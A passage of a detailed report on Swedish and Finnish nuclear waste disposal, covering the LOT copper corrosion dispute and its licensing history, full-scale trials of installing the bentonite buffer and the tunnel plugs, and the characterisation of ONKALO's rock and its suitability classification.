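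The test has two further weaknesses because of its age. The pipes were ordinary plumbing-grade copper, while the coupons were the purer grade planned for canisters. Before installation, SKB also dipped two of the S2 coupons in a culture that probably contained sulphide-producing bacteria, but by 2020 it had lost the records of the procedure. Those coupons looked no different from the rest.

### Two readings of the same metal

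SKB attributes the damage to air left in the parcels. Johansson and colleagues estimated that each parcel had held about 70 litres of air, in the clay, in the sand above and below it, and in the gaps on either side of the clay. The oxygen in that air could have removed 13.2 µm from the whole pipe. The S2 pipe had lost an average of about 1.5 µm over its full length, and the A3 pipe about 5.1 µm. The hot ends lost more because oxygen reacts faster there, and more oxygen could flow in from the cold end while the gap beside the pipe was still open. The coupons were sealed inside the clay, so oxygen reached them only by slow diffusion.

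The 13.2 µm is only an upper limit, however, and corrosion in a parcel could fall below it for many reasons. By this estimate, copper corrosion consumed about a ninth of the oxygen in S2 and less than two-fifths in A3. Minerals and bacteria presumably consumed the rest, but no instrument recorded this. The limit also depends on how much air the injected groundwater pushed out. If the water completely filled the outer gap and the sand, the remaining oxygen could have corroded only about 4.3 µm of copper, less than A3 lost. SKB thinks complete filling is unlikely, and adds that the titanium tubes had been open to the tunnel for four months before heating began, which let in more air.

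The Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG), which represents environmental groups in the licensing, points out that the injected water came from deep rock and contained no oxygen. MKG's *Scientifically inferior SKB report on copper corrosion in LOT project* argues that there was oxygen-free water next to the pipes before the heaters came on, and that bacteria used up the oxygen left in the clay before it could reach the copper. If so, most of the corrosion must have happened without oxygen, which SKB's theory doesn't allow. Two KTH researchers, Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf, told SSM the same and called the corrosion catastrophic.

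MKG reasonably asked why A3 had lost more copper after 20 years than A2 after six if both had started with similar amounts of oxygen. SKB answers that the clay near the hottest part of A3 took four to six years to swell fully, compared with less than two in A2, so the gap probably stayed open longer. That is plausible, but SKB proposed it after seeing the result. MKG also doubted that much corrosion could have happened at 15 °C during the four months before heating, because the inside of the pipes was open to tunnel air for 20 years and barely corroded except near the bottom. This weakens one of SKB's explanations for A3, although leftover air could still have reacted quickly once the copper was hot.

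Other parts of the critics' case are weaker. As evidence that oxygen disappears quickly, they cite an Äspö experiment in which bacteria consumed it within days, but that was in open fractures in the rock. In compacted clay, bacteria have little room, water or food. The critics also cite two Swiss tests with large steel heaters. Steel uses up oxygen as it rusts, and LOT had no steel. In one of the Swiss tests, FEBEX, copper had a pit 100 µm deep after 18 years. But SSM's review found that the rust in FEBEX needed about ten times as much oxygen as the test had started with, so air must have leaked in.

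The critics are right that cuprite proves little, since it could form with or without oxygen. The blue-green compound under the bottom plates is harder to interpret. Under standard thermodynamics it suggests that oxygen was present, and oxygen could have entered through one of the open titanium tubes, which ended in the sand just below each plate. The KTH researchers reply that the compound is also stable without oxygen.

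The coupons are the best evidence that corrosion slowed almost to a stop. The 20-year coupons lost less copper than the 6-year ones, which lost less than those from the first two years. A coupon can't regain lost copper, so the differences must come from the conditions in each parcel, but substantial steady corrosion would have caused larger losses in the older parcels. Even if the whole loss had happened at a constant rate without oxygen, that rate would have been only 0.02 to 0.07 µm a year. This limit holds whichever side is right about the mechanism, but it applies only to average losses from copper inside the clay at moderate temperatures, so it doesn't settle what happened on the hot pipes.

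MKG (2020) told SSM it was concerned that unexpected corrosion over 20 years would show the theory behind SKB's long-term calculations to be wrong. Its case did not rest on extrapolating the 20-year result into the far future. Corrosion from trapped air stops after a limited amount of damage, but a reaction with water has no such limit.

### What would separate the two

SKB did not measure the oxygen in the clay beside the copper or the copper's electrical potential, which drops when oxygen disappears. These records would have been the most useful, because together with several measurements of the corrosion over time, they could have shown whether the copper went on corroding after the oxygen had gone. Judging by other tests, SKB thinks the oxygen was probably gone within a year. MKG thinks it went sooner, so they disagree about a few months for which there are no measurements.

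Even that record might not settle the question, because copper(II) stuck to the clay can keep corroding the metal after the oxygen has gone. Hydrogen is a better marker because corrosion by water produces it and corrosion by oxygen or copper(II) does not. If water had caused all the corrosion on the A3 pipe, it would have released about 12 litres of hydrogen at atmospheric pressure. Sulphide also produces hydrogen, so the experimenters would have to keep it out and use a vessel tight enough to hold the gas.

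The LOT team looked for hydrogen inside the pipe metal and found an excess only in the corroded surface. Once they had ground and filed that off, the metal contained no more hydrogen than a spare pipe from storage. The KTH researchers objected that this grade of copper contains oxygen, which would hide the hydrogen uptake that worried them.

MKG wanted SSM to demand new, simpler versions of LOT with oxygen sensors, which it said would be cheap. SSM replied that field tests are unsuitable for studying a single reaction because the clay wets unevenly, air can seep down from the tunnel, and nobody can control all the conditions. It preferred sealed laboratory vessels. That preference is sound for deciding whether copper reacts with water, but less convincing for the narrower question of how long oxygen lasts beside copper in clay as it wets, which sensors in a field test could answer reasonably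 well.

Researchers have done much of this work in laboratories. Johansson and colleagues cite careful experiments that they say have thoroughly tested the reaction between copper and water. SSM concludes from the past decade's research, including Finnish and Canadian studies, that the accepted theory stands. However, a 2015 review for SSM noted that nobody had definitively explained the hydrogen in some of the experiments.

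SSM's external reviewers, Hicks, Baldwin and Scully (2021), accepted in *Quality assurance review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT experiment* that heat-driven corrosion without oxygen, before any sulphide arrives, could also explain the data. They found nothing in LOT to show that SKB's interpretation was wrong, and thought the early timing of most of the corrosion counted against the alternative. SSM concluded that LOT can neither confirm corrosion by water nor completely rule it out.

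### The court's five questions

The dispute reached the government through two opinions delivered on the same day, 23 January 2018. SSM recommended approval. The court accepted the site, the rock and the clay but not the canister. Its press release, as quoted by the campaign website nonuclear.se, said that it could not "find that the final repository is safe in the long-term" on the existing safety assessment. The Land and Environment Court (2018) would call the project permissible only if SKB showed that it met the Environmental Code despite uncertainty about five things:

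- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide, in which corrosion and tension together open cracks
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which the metal takes up hydrogen and becomes brittle
- the effect of the fuel's radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement

The court also wanted SKB to consider how the "sauna effect" could influence pitting and cracking. This happens when water boils or evaporates near a hot canister in clay that is still partly dry, leaving its salts behind.

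SSM and the court differed partly over timing. SSM will review safety again before each later step, so it could leave some uncertainty until then. According to MKG, the court held that the Environmental Code requires the applicant to show safety before the government decides. SKB conceded in *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* that it had not fully answered the court's questions about copper. It still maintained in *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* that none of the processes in question would affect long-term safety.

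The environment minister, Karolina Skog, said there would be no decision that year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Diverging recommendations on Sweden's spent nuclear fuel repository* (2018). The government let SKB respond, and in spring 2019 the company submitted a supplement covering all five points. For sulphide, it could draw on laboratory tests that exposed copper to controlled doses, because too little sulphide reached the copper in LOT to show much. SSM had its own experts review the supplement, published their reports as SSM (2019), and told the government in September 2019 that SKB had answered the court satisfactorily.

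### LOT enters the licensing

SKB lifted the two LOT parcels that same autumn. MKG called the retrieval secret and said that SKB at first refused to publish any copper results until the government had decided. According to MKG (2021), SKB changed its mind that December and promised to publish all of them, including those from the heated pipes. The external review for SSM gives a milder account, in which SKB had stated the 2019 date in its 2016 research programme and filmed the work. Even so, it would have been hard to defend withholding copper results from a government that was assessing copper.

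SSM then decided to check the work itself. Between September 2020 and March 2021 its reviewers questioned SKB at three meetings and visited the laboratory in Stockholm that had examined the metal. SKB kept some documents, including its orders to the laboratory, out of the public file but let SSM's staff read them on a visit. MKG objected that nobody could check the quality of the results without these documents.

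MKG's most serious complaint was that the pipe sections SKB cut through and examined under the microscope came from just above the hottest zone. The group suspected that SKB had avoided the worst corrosion. The KTH researchers expected pits of about 100 µm in the hottest parts, and of 0.5 to 1 millimetre in the bottom plates. SSM agreed that samples from the hottest parts might have added information, but held that the copper in the clay already gave an acceptable measure of the total loss there. The clay measurements are acceptable for the average loss, but they can't reveal pits. Even a one-millimetre pit would go only a fiftieth of the way through a canister's shell, so the missing samples would mainly have been useful for checking the theory.

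SSM found the work reliable and the results as expected. It also found that LOT added nothing specific on any of the court's five questions, because SKB had not designed the test to answer them, sulphide had barely reached the copper, and the heaters gave off no radiation. By then, both sides had been arguing over the experiment for more than a year.

In *The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) approves unscientific LOT experiment copper corrosion*, MKG accused the regulator of ignoring the critics. In June 2021 the group and its members asked the government to have the hottest pipe sections and the bottom plates studied before deciding. MKG argued that the government should wait until every uncertainty had been resolved. SSM replied that uncertainties matter in proportion to their effect on the calculated risk, and that money for research is limited. No safety case could remove every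 uncertainty, but the request for further study was modest, since it needed only a few weeks of microscope work on metal already out of the ground.

### The government's decision and after

The government approved the repository in January 2022 without waiting for such a study. In doing so, ministers considered the court's condition met, as SSM had advised in 2019 and again after its LOT review. Any remaining doubts about copper were left to SSM's later reviews. Looking back on the episode, SSM staff Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023) recall that the main concerns raised in the court hearings, in consultations and by the government were all about how long the canisters would last.

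In autumn 2024 the Land and Environment Court granted the environmental permit, six years after it had expressed doubts about the canister. The government had already decided that the repository could go ahead, so the court's main task was to set conditions. The court expected the repository to operate for about 70 years, according to GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*.

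SSM wants SKB to reserve a niche at Forsmark for demonstrations during construction and operation, possibly including new long-term tests. SSM's reviewers suggested closer analysis of pits, sulphide and hydrogen for the last LOT parcel, S3, though SSM doubted that the results would change much.

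## Trials of installing the clay buffer and the tunnel plugs

SKB and Posiva had to show that crews could install the clay buffer and tunnel plugs as the safety case assumes, in wet rock and next to a hot canister. They tested this at full scale, and problems in several trials led them to change the design or the order of work.

### Filling one deposition hole

*Buffer design and installation method* (Luterkort, Johannesson and Eriksson, 2017) describes how SKB filled a hole at Äspö. Workers first levelled the floor of the hole with concrete and putty so that the stack of clay would stand straight. They lowered in a solid 2.1-tonne clay disc and stacked ten clay rings of about 1.3 tonnes each on it, measuring the distance from each ring to the rock. A deposition machine then lowered the canister, which held electric heaters instead of fuel, into the rings, leaving a centimetre of clearance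 all round. The workers placed solid blocks on top; a real hole would have five. Finally, they poured small pellets of dry clay into the 5-centimetre slot between the blocks and the rock.

The tolerances are tight for objects of this weight:

| Item | Target | Allowed variation |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the hole | 1,750 mm | ±5 mm |
| Lean of the hole over its full depth | None | 25 mm |
| Slope of the floor across the width of a block | None | 3.6 mm |
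| Outer diameter of a block | 1,650 mm | ±1 mm |
| Density of a ring, including its water | 2,057 kg/m³ | ±20 kg/m³ |
| Density of the poured pellets, including their water | 1,035 kg/m³ | ±40 kg/m³ |

Posiva's holes have the same diameter but come in three depths, from 6.6 to 8.3 metres, because its reactors use fuel of different lengths.

Nobody can correct the density of the clay later. As Juvankoski, Holt and Rantamäki (2014), in *Designed Buffer Components for Finnish KBS-3V Concept*, point out, the companies control only the density of the blocks and pellets and the volume they fill. Groundwater makes the clay swell into the gaps but adds no clay. Around the canister, SKB's rings take up about 80.5 per cent of the space between copper and rock, the pellets take up 17.3 per cent, and the rest is an empty gap. The dry density is therefore:

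0.805 × 1,758 + 0.173 × 900 ≈ 1,570 kg/m³

SKB and Posiva want the saturated clay to exert a pressure of 3 to 10 MPa on its surroundings. For the bentonite SKB used, this requires a dry density of 1,486 to 1,591 kg/m³. SKB aims near the top of that range because the clay will rise by an estimated 17.5 centimetres, 4 centimetres before the tunnel is full and the rest as the clay compresses the backfill above it. This rise lowers the average dry density to about 1,520 kg/m³.

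The same calculation gives a density around the canister of about 1,415 kg/m³ without the pellets, which is below the limit even before the clay rises. A hole 5 millimetres too wide lowers the density by only about 5 kg/m³.

SKB applies the limits to the average over the hole and assumes that the clay evens out completely. Above and below the canister, where the blocks are solid, the design gives a density of 1,610 kg/m³ and a pressure of up to 11.4 MPa in pure water, so it meets the upper limit only on average.

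### A sheet to keep the clay dry

In its 2011 application, SKB planned to fill every hole in a tunnel before backfilling any of the tunnel. The clay blocks in the first holes would stand for up to three months with nothing above to hold them down. To stop them from taking up water and swelling, SKB planned to surround them with a protective sheet, then pull the sheet out at the end and pour in the pellets.

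Early trials of the sheet failed. The canister's heat drove water out of the clay as vapour, which condensed on the inside of the sheet and ran down to the bottom block, making it swell. Other blocks dried and cracked, and SKB feared that loose pieces would jam the sheet in the hole. It considered controlling the air in the hole or coating the blocks, but dropped both ideas and tested two other methods, one for dry holes and one for wet ones, each for 90 days with a full-size heated canister.

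In the dry hole, which took in 1.15 litres of water a day, the crew used no sheet and poured the pellets straight after placing the blocks. The stack rose by 4 centimetres on average. Every block cracked, and some cracks ran through the rings. Luterkort and colleagues consider the cracks acceptable because the pellets held the pieces in place and the clay should seal itself as it saturates. The hottest point on the canister reached 77 °C, close to the predicted 76 °C, but the clay near the top of the canister was damper than the modellers had expected.

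For wet holes, SKB used the same model to compare four kinds of hood that would cover only the upper part of the buffer. It chose a tarpaulin hood that reached down to about the top of the canister. The crew left the slot below the hood empty, expecting the canister's heat to keep the clay dry and planning to pump out any water that collected.

The stack rose by 3 centimetres in the first month and then sank by 2 centimetres. A camera lowered into the slot showed cracks several centimetres wide in the top two rings, and large pieces had broken off. By the end the rings had shrunk so much that an 8-centimetre gap separated the top ring from the block above, which was resting on the canister lid. Pieces of clay had fallen into the slot, where they would have blocked the pellets and left the clay less dense than planned.

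The modellers had treated the stack as airtight. When they added a narrow opening at a joint between the blocks, the model showed hot, moist air flowing from the gap beside the canister to the cooler slot outside, where its water condensed on the clay. The wet clay swelled and cracked, the cracks let more air through, and the moving air then dried and shrank the blocks. With the opening, the model also reproduced the damp clay in the dry-hole test. The modellers found this explanation after the failure, and it works only for some widths of opening, but it accounts for two tests with different slots. It also means that much of the damaging water probably came from the clay itself, so a sheet against groundwater could not have kept it out.

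SKB's engineers recommended giving up sheets and hoods and installing blocks, canister and pellets together. To estimate how many holes this would suit, they used a fracture network model of Forsmark with 6,916 possible deposition holes. In one simulated version of the rock, 6,062 of these (88 per cent) took in less than about 0.14 litres of water a day. The dry trial hole took in eight times that amount, so they judged the method robust for about 6,000 holes.

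The count is cautious in one respect, because more than 6,300 holes in the same simulation take in less than half a litre a day, which is still well below the trial hole. But it relies on a single successful test and on a statistical model of rock in which nobody has yet dug a tunnel. At Äspö such statistics were a poor guide to individual holes, but SKB can measure each hole at Forsmark after boring it.

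SKB has about 6,000 canisters to bury, so rejecting the wetter holes would leave hardly any spares. The engineers therefore suggested filling those holes last, when the tunnel backfill reaches them, so that the backfill soon holds the clay down. They expected this to make most of the remaining holes usable, though it would require more switching between machines in the same tunnel. They have not found the highest inflow at which the method works.

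Because of the trials, SKB now allows for the 4-centimetre rise when it sets the density of the blocks. The trials also led it to calculate how hot the clay would get after some of it had dried, because dry clay conducts heat less well. For a hole with no inflow, it calculated 85 °C, below the 100 °C limit, but the model left out the air leaking between the blocks.

### The Canister Retrieval Test

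The hole that SKB used for the dry trial had already held a heated canister for six years. SKB installed that full-size canister in the autumn of 1999, with clay blocks and pellets, to test how to retrieve a canister from saturated clay. The team filled the spaces between the pellets with water at the start and supplied more through filters on the wall of the hole. A concrete plug and a steel lid, anchored to the rock, took the place of the backfill. SKB switched off the heaters in October 2005 and took about 430 cores from the upper part of the buffer between January and March 2006. *Canister Retrieval Test* (Johannesson, 2007) describes the condition of the clay after the test.

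The clay beside the canister was saturated, or very nearly. The middle of the blocks above the canister was still less than 90 per cent saturated after six years with a water supply. The pellets had started with a dry density of about 1,000 kg/m³ and the rings with about 1,780 kg/m³. Swelling had narrowed the difference, but it was still noticeable. The clay was fairly uniform from the canister to about the middle of the buffer, then became gradually wetter towards the rock.

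This is the best direct check among these trials on SKB's assumption that the clay evens out, and it only partly supports the assumption. Some of the unevenness may come from the test itself, because the filters did not cover the whole wall, cables ran up through the pellets, and the blocks may have stood off-centre. But a dry hole at Forsmark would take far longer to reach even this state. Six years of data can't show whether the remaining difference would have disappeared.

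Johannesson calculated from the densities that the top of the buffer had risen by about 4 centimetres, while the plug above it had moved only 2. The clay had probably risen the rest of the way before the team anchored the plug. Three sensors in the clay recorded maximum pressures of 4.7, 6.1 and 7.0 MPa. The water content of samples taken beside them implied 8.2 MPa, or about 6.2 if the samples had dried a little in storage, as Johannesson suspected. The coating on the heater cables had become brittle and cracked, exposing the conductors, which probably explains earlier trouble with the heaters.

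Swollen clay holds a canister too firmly for a machine to pull it out. SKB removed the upper part of the buffer mechanically, then turned the rest into a slurry with a salt solution and pumped it away. Salt helps because bentonite swells less in salty water. The test shows that a crew can free a canister from saturated clay without cutting the clay right beside the copper. It does not cover full retrieval from a repository, where workers would first have to break through a plug and dig out the backfill, and where the fuel would give off radiation and heat.

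SKB kept the layout of blocks and pellets but tightened the dimensions. The blocks from 1999 tapered by up to 2 centimetres, and the hole was 12 millimetres wider than nominal, so the slot averaged 6.1 centimetres. For the later trials, SKB machined the blocks on a lathe to within about a millimetre.

### Two plugs

The plug of a deposition tunnel has to hold back the backfill, limit leakage and keep air from circulating into the closed tunnel. According to Börgesson, Sandén and colleagues (2015), leakage past the plug must be small enough for water pressure to build up behind it, because fast-flowing water would wash clay out of the tunnel. SKB had tested several earlier designs, including two reinforced concrete domes and a plug at Äspö in the 1990s that leaked too much.

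SKB and Posiva then worked together on two new full-scale plugs, DOMPLU at Äspö and POPLU in ONKALO.

| | DOMPLU | POPLU |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Dome, 1.8 m thick at the centre | Wedge, 6 m long, in two sections |
| Concrete | Unreinforced | Reinforced with stainless steel |
| Seal | Half a metre of bentonite blocks, and grout | Bentonite strips around the edge, and grout |
| Cast | March 2013 | July and September 2015 |
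| Highest water pressure | 8.1 MPa | 4.1 MPa |
| Leakage | 1–2 litres an hour at 4 MPa | "Excessive" at 4.1 MPa |

Both used concrete with a low pH, because the alkaline water from ordinary cement can damage bentonite.

For DOMPLU, the crew cut an eight-sided slot into the rock with a wire saw to give the dome a smooth surface to press against. Behind the dome they built the bentonite seal, a layer of gravel to drain off water while the concrete hardened, and one metre of hand-stacked backfill. This was enough backfill to load the plug but too little to test the backfilling method. Posiva later tested backfilling with its installation machine over almost 12 metres of tunnel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes backfilling trial run at repository*.

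Concrete shrinks as it hardens, which could open a leak around the edge of the dome. To prevent this, the engineers ran cold water through pipes in the dome about 100 days after casting, cooling it to 1 °C so that it would shrink away from the rock. They then injected grout into the joint, so that the dome would press against the rock as it warmed and expanded. The method only partly worked. The sensors recorded a gap of no more than 0.1 millimetres, compared with the 4 or so expected if the concrete had shrunk freely, and the dome gained on average about half the compression that the engineers had calculated.

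*Full-scale test of the Dome Plug for KBS-3V deposition tunnels* (Enzell and Malm, 2019) describes a test in which SKB planned to raise the water pressure behind the plug to 7 MPa. At 3.1 MPa, water began to pour out through a pipe carrying sensor cables and through a fracture that reached the tunnel 14 metres beyond the plug. SKB then limited the pressure to 4 MPa, close to the highest groundwater pressure it expects in the repository, and held it there for about three years.

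In September 2014 the pumps were pushing in 399 millilitres of water a minute to hold that pressure. Of this, 43 millilitres came out at the plug and almost 350 escaped through the rock. In *System design and full-scale testing of the Dome Plug*, Grahm, Malm and Eriksson (2015) attributed the falling leakage at the plug mostly to the clay seal taking up water. The leakage continued to fall, to 17–33 millilitres a minute, or 9 to 18 cubic metres a year. When SKB stopped the pumps in 2017, the pressure settled at about 1.5 MPa, which Enzell and Malm take to be the natural pressure in the rock there. So water pressure built up behind the plug without pumping, as the design requires.

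Enzell and Malm regard leakage of 1–2 litres an hour as an upper limit for this design, because SKB applied more pressure than the surrounding groundwater would have. This limit holds only if the rock around other plugs is at least as tight. SKB had drilled and pressure-tested a pilot hole to find a good spot for DOMPLU, yet water still leaked around the plug. This bypass also weakened the seal, which stayed drier than expected in the middle and exerted a pressure of only 0.2 to 1.9 MPa.

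To test whether gas could leak through the plug, SKB drained the gravel layer in June 2017 and filled it with helium at 0.4 bar above atmospheric pressure. Over 18 hours the pressure rose slightly as groundwater seeped in, and a detector found no helium on the open side of the dome. The result was good but did not rule out a small gas leak, because the measured water inflow was about 50% more than the pressure rise required. Enzell and Malm think the uncertainties are large enough to explain the difference.

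In August SKB raised the water pressure to 8.1 MPa, but leakage through the rock kept it from reaching its target of 9 MPa. The water and the swelling clay together put a load of up to 10 MPa on the dome, and the concrete showed no significant cracks.

SKB then demolished the plug and found a large water-filled cavity at the top of the dome. Technicians had examined the concrete with ultrasound, radar and two methods based on tapping the surface, but none of these had detected it. The dome had carried its load despite the cavity, which is some evidence that the design is strong. The failure to detect the cavity raises doubts about quality control, because SKB will need 150 to 200 plugs at Forsmark and can't demolish each one to check it.

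While the test was running, SKB changed its reference design to match DOMPLU. The demolition also showed that workers can break through such a plug if they need to reach a canister.

The plug in Posiva's POPLU trial relied on concrete and grout, with only thin bentonite strips in place of a clay seal. It was designed for tunnels with less water. When Posiva received its construction licence, it had cast the plug but not yet grouted the edges.

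Posiva began raising the pressure in mid-January 2016 and reached 1.4 MPa over a month. A shorter test then reached 4.1 MPa over three days, and the plug leaked too much. Posiva decided to grout the joint again, with a better mix and a different method, and to repeat the test at up to 4.2 MPa. The *Final Report* (2016) of DOPAS, the European project that included both plugs, appeared before the repeat test, so it is evidence that Posiva could build the wedge but not that the wedge was tight.

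The failure suggests that the weak point of a concrete plug is its joint with the rock. Posiva responded to the leak by repairing this joint rather than redesigning the concrete. DOMPLU had half a metre of clay to back up its grout, but a plug without such a seal depends much more on how well the crew injects the joint.

According to DOPAS, its plugs should also not be copied directly, because each contained parts that a repository would not have and stood in rock particular to its site. DOPAS also concluded that building dozens of plugs still requires work on industrial methods. For SKB, that work includes finding a tight enough stretch of rock for every plug, in tunnels whose positions also depend on where the canisters can go.

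## ONKALO: studying the rock of the repository site itself

Posiva can already work at its repository site, in ONKALO, which makes it easier to find a tight stretch of rock for every plug and canister. It can use what it measures there directly, but digging changes the rock, and Posiva has to accept those changes in the repository's own rock.

### What the tunnel does to the rock

The tunnel is at atmospheric pressure, so groundwater flows in from every side. At Äspö, this drew up deep salt water. Posiva compared several positions for ONKALO's entrance, and one of the main criteria was how little the tunnel would disturb the future repository, particularly by letting in water (Lehto and Vuorio, 2013, *Current Status of the Nuclear Waste Management Programme in Finland*). The access tunnel slopes down at 1 in 10 for about 5 kilometres, with three shafts to the surface. STUK supervised the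 digging as if ONKALO were already a nuclear facility.

By late 2012, about 40 litres of water a minute were leaking into ONKALO in total. Per kilometre of tunnel, that is roughly a hundredth of the inflow SKB measured at Äspö. Part of the difference comes from the rock and part from the large amount of grout Posiva's crews had to inject into fractures. The inflow to the finished tunnel therefore doesn't show how tight the rock itself is, so Posiva has to measure that in a borehole before grouting.

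Grout made with ordinary cement, like ordinary concrete, harms bentonite. Silica gel is an alternative, but in 2015 STUK's reviewers still wanted Posiva to test how well it works. The tunnel also lets in air and mixes waters that used to be separate, which can feed sulphide-producing bacteria. Posiva set up an experiment in groundwater from below 300 metres to find out how fast the bacteria produce sulphide and whether mixing or nutrients limit the process.

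Boreholes are a further constraint because each one is a possible path for water. Posiva had drilled 57 deep holes from the surface by autumn 2012 and planned no more in the near future, so it has to get more information from each hole and depends more on predictions.

### From boreholes to a model of the site

The work starts with surface boreholes and trenches dug down to the bedrock, because little rock is exposed on the island. Underground, drillers bore a pilot hole along part of the line of a planned tunnel. Geologists examine the core and the hole, the crew blasts out the tunnel, and the geologists then map its walls. They record fractures, rock types and leaks, take water samples and keep monitoring how the groundwater responds.

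Much of the information on water comes from the Posiva Flow Log, a probe that closes off a short stretch of borehole and measures how much water enters it. Posiva combines the results to build separate models of the geology, the rock's mechanical behaviour, groundwater flow, water chemistry and the movement of dissolved substances. Together these models make up the site description, which covers the site's present state and how it reached that state.

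The rock is mostly gneiss, cut by dykes of coarse granite. The gneiss is layered, a structure known as foliation, so its properties depend on direction. Johansson, Siren and Kemppainen (2015) report in *ONKALO* that heat spread about 1.2 times as fast in one direction as in the other during a heating test 140 metres down. They also report that the gneiss is about 1.4 times as stiff in one direction as in the other. Posiva needs the heat ratio to decide how far apart to place hot canisters.

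### Predicting the next stretch of tunnel

Posiva's geologists used the model to predict what a pilot hole, and then the tunnel itself, would encounter, and compared each prediction with the result. Posiva wanted to learn from these comparisons whether it could forecast conditions in the repository rock, where it can't drill many more holes.

Jalonen, Aaltonen and Äikäs (2014), in *Going Underground for Testing and Demonstration*, conclude that ONKALO largely confirmed what Posiva had inferred from the surface before 2001. They write that it also produced important new data on rock stress, the chemistry of the water in the rock's pores, and the details of the fractures. Stress and small fractures were also among the weak points of the Äspö predictions, so the results from the two sites are broadly consistent on what surface investigation does well. But Jalonen, Aaltonen and Äikäs all work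 for Posiva, and "largely confirms" is much less precise than the property-by-property comparison SKB published for Äspö. Lehto and Vuorio, also writing for Posiva, are more cautious, and say the digging showed that knowledge of the bedrock is limited and that the company has to "prepare for the unexpected".

STUK's outside reviewers were less satisfied. In *The disposal site and underground construction*, Chapman, Bath and colleagues (2015) described the predictive ability of Posiva's fracture network model as limited and asked for more useful data from the comparisons. They wanted blind predictions, expressed as probabilities and made before each tunnel was dug and each hole bored.

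A fracture network model gives the probability that a hole will be too wet, so one hole can hardly prove it wrong. Suppose the predicted rate is one hole in ten, and three of the first ten are too wet. If the model is right, three or more would be too wet about 7 per cent of the time, but thirty in the first hundred would be practically impossible. A test therefore needs dozens of holes, and Posiva could not have that many before it began to build the repository.

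### The Rock Suitability Classification

Posiva developed the Rock Suitability Classification (RSC) while digging ONKALO so that it could recognise unsuitable holes in time, without needing to know in advance which holes would be suitable. It tested a first set of criteria there before adopting a second. The criteria mainly concern rock stability, fractures and faults, water flow and water chemistry.

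Posiva applies the classification at four scales, from large to small:

1. For the whole repository, geologists locate the major fracture zones, and the designers keep the tunnels a set distance away from them.
2. For a panel, which is a central tunnel and the deposition tunnels that branch off it, they repeat this with more detailed data.
3. For a deposition tunnel, they drill a pilot hole along its line and make a preliminary assessment. After the excavation they map the walls and decide which sections may have deposition holes.
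4. For a deposition hole, they examine the bored hole, measure the inflow and accept or reject it.

A distant earthquake can make a fracture slip, and larger fractures can slip further. The canister has to survive a slip of 5 centimetres, so a hole must not cross a fracture that could slip further than that. Geologists can't see how far a fracture extends into the rock, but they can see whether it runs all the way round the tunnel, across the roof, both walls and the floor. The simplest rule treats any such fracture as large and rejects every hole it would cut. An extended version, developed in Sweden, also rejects holes if the same fracture cuts five or more of them, which catches flat-lying fractures that pass below the tunnel floor.

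This rule rejects good rock, since most fractures that cross a tunnel are fairly small. When geologists modelled a set of them in ONKALO, most were less than 50 metres across, though a few reached 100 to 200 metres. The larger ones tended to have polished, wavy surfaces and at least 2 millimetres of mineral filling, and many leaked. These signs help geologists judge a fracture's size but cannot measure it. SSM's *Review of the geological mapping and geophysical measurement techniques* (2014) reports that in Posiva's studies seismic reflection was poor at finding large fractures that crossed the tunnel. SSM's reviewers therefore recommended applying the strict rule conservatively.

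### One hole, worked through

The first hole Posiva bored for fuel is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). Near a planned hole of that size, a fracture might run all the way round the tunnel and slope down along it at 45 degrees. The tunnel is 4.4 metres high, so the fracture would be at least that big, but it could be a hundred times bigger.

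If the fracture keeps its slope, it will reach the depth of the bottom of the hole 8.4 metres further along the tunnel. With the width of the hole added, it rules out about 10 metres of tunnel. Posiva plans about 30 holes in a 330-metre tunnel, or one every 11 metres, so this fracture would eliminate one position, or perhaps none if the neighbouring holes can be moved a little. A fracture sloping at 70 degrees would rule out only about 5 metres.

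A deposition hole that avoids that fracture may still cross a small one that carries water. The 2012 criteria limit inflow into a deposition hole to 0.1 litres a minute. SKB has published a conversion for horizontal tunnels of nearly the same width at Olkiluoto, in which a fracture with a transmissivity of 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s lets in 0.004 litres a minute. By that conversion, the limit corresponds to a transmissivity of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, or an opening of about 0.015 millimetres in a smooth fracture with parallel walls. If the opening were twice as wide, the inflow would be eight times the limit and Posiva would have to reject the hole.

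The limit allows an inflow of 144 litres a day, about 125 times that of the hole at Äspö in which SKB successfully installed clay without a protective sheet. A hole can therefore pass the classification and still be awkward to fill.

Data from the same study allow a rough estimate of the pass rate. Away from the major zones, boreholes at Olkiluoto cross about four water-bearing fractures per 100 metres. An 8.4-metre hole would cross 0.34 on average, and if the fractures were scattered at random, about 70 per cent of holes would meet none. Some of the others would meet only fractures too tight to matter. The most conductive fractures cluster near the zones, which should leave more holes dry elsewhere. But steep boreholes tend to miss steep fractures, so the true number of fractures may be higher. The estimate also leaves out the holes that Posiva could not use because of large fractures.

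### The trial in the demonstration tunnels

Posiva tried out the whole procedure in four demonstration tunnels at a depth of about 420 metres. Two, about 50 and 100 metres long, were for boring deposition holes and testing other methods, and one of them later housed the heated full-scale test. The other two, each about 20 metres long, were for the plug trial.

The geologists took cores from the pilot holes, measured the water flow and surveyed the rock with seismic and electrical methods. They made preliminary assessments, mapped the finished tunnels and then decided on individual holes. Jalonen and colleagues conclude that the criteria work in practice and that staff can carry out every stage, from investigation to decision. Posiva also used the classification to choose the tunnel for its POPLU plug, and the stretch where it was built had no leaking fractures. When the plug later leaked,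 the cause was the joint between the concrete and the rock.

Jalonen and colleagues do not report what share of positions passed the trial, so their account shows that Posiva can apply the classification, but not how much rock the criteria would reject or how often they would wrongly accept a hole. A wrong acceptance would be hard to discover in any case, because only an earthquake or a very long time would reveal an unseen large fracture.

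The classification also included little about the damage done by digging. Blasting leaves a layer of cracked rock under the tunnel floor, through which water could flow from one hole to the next. Posiva had been studying this layer since 2009 in a side chamber 345 metres down. Chapman and colleagues wanted Posiva to combine radar, electrical and hydraulic tests into one routine procedure for every deposition tunnel, and to consider making the damage one of its criteria.

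### POSE: how much stress the rock can take

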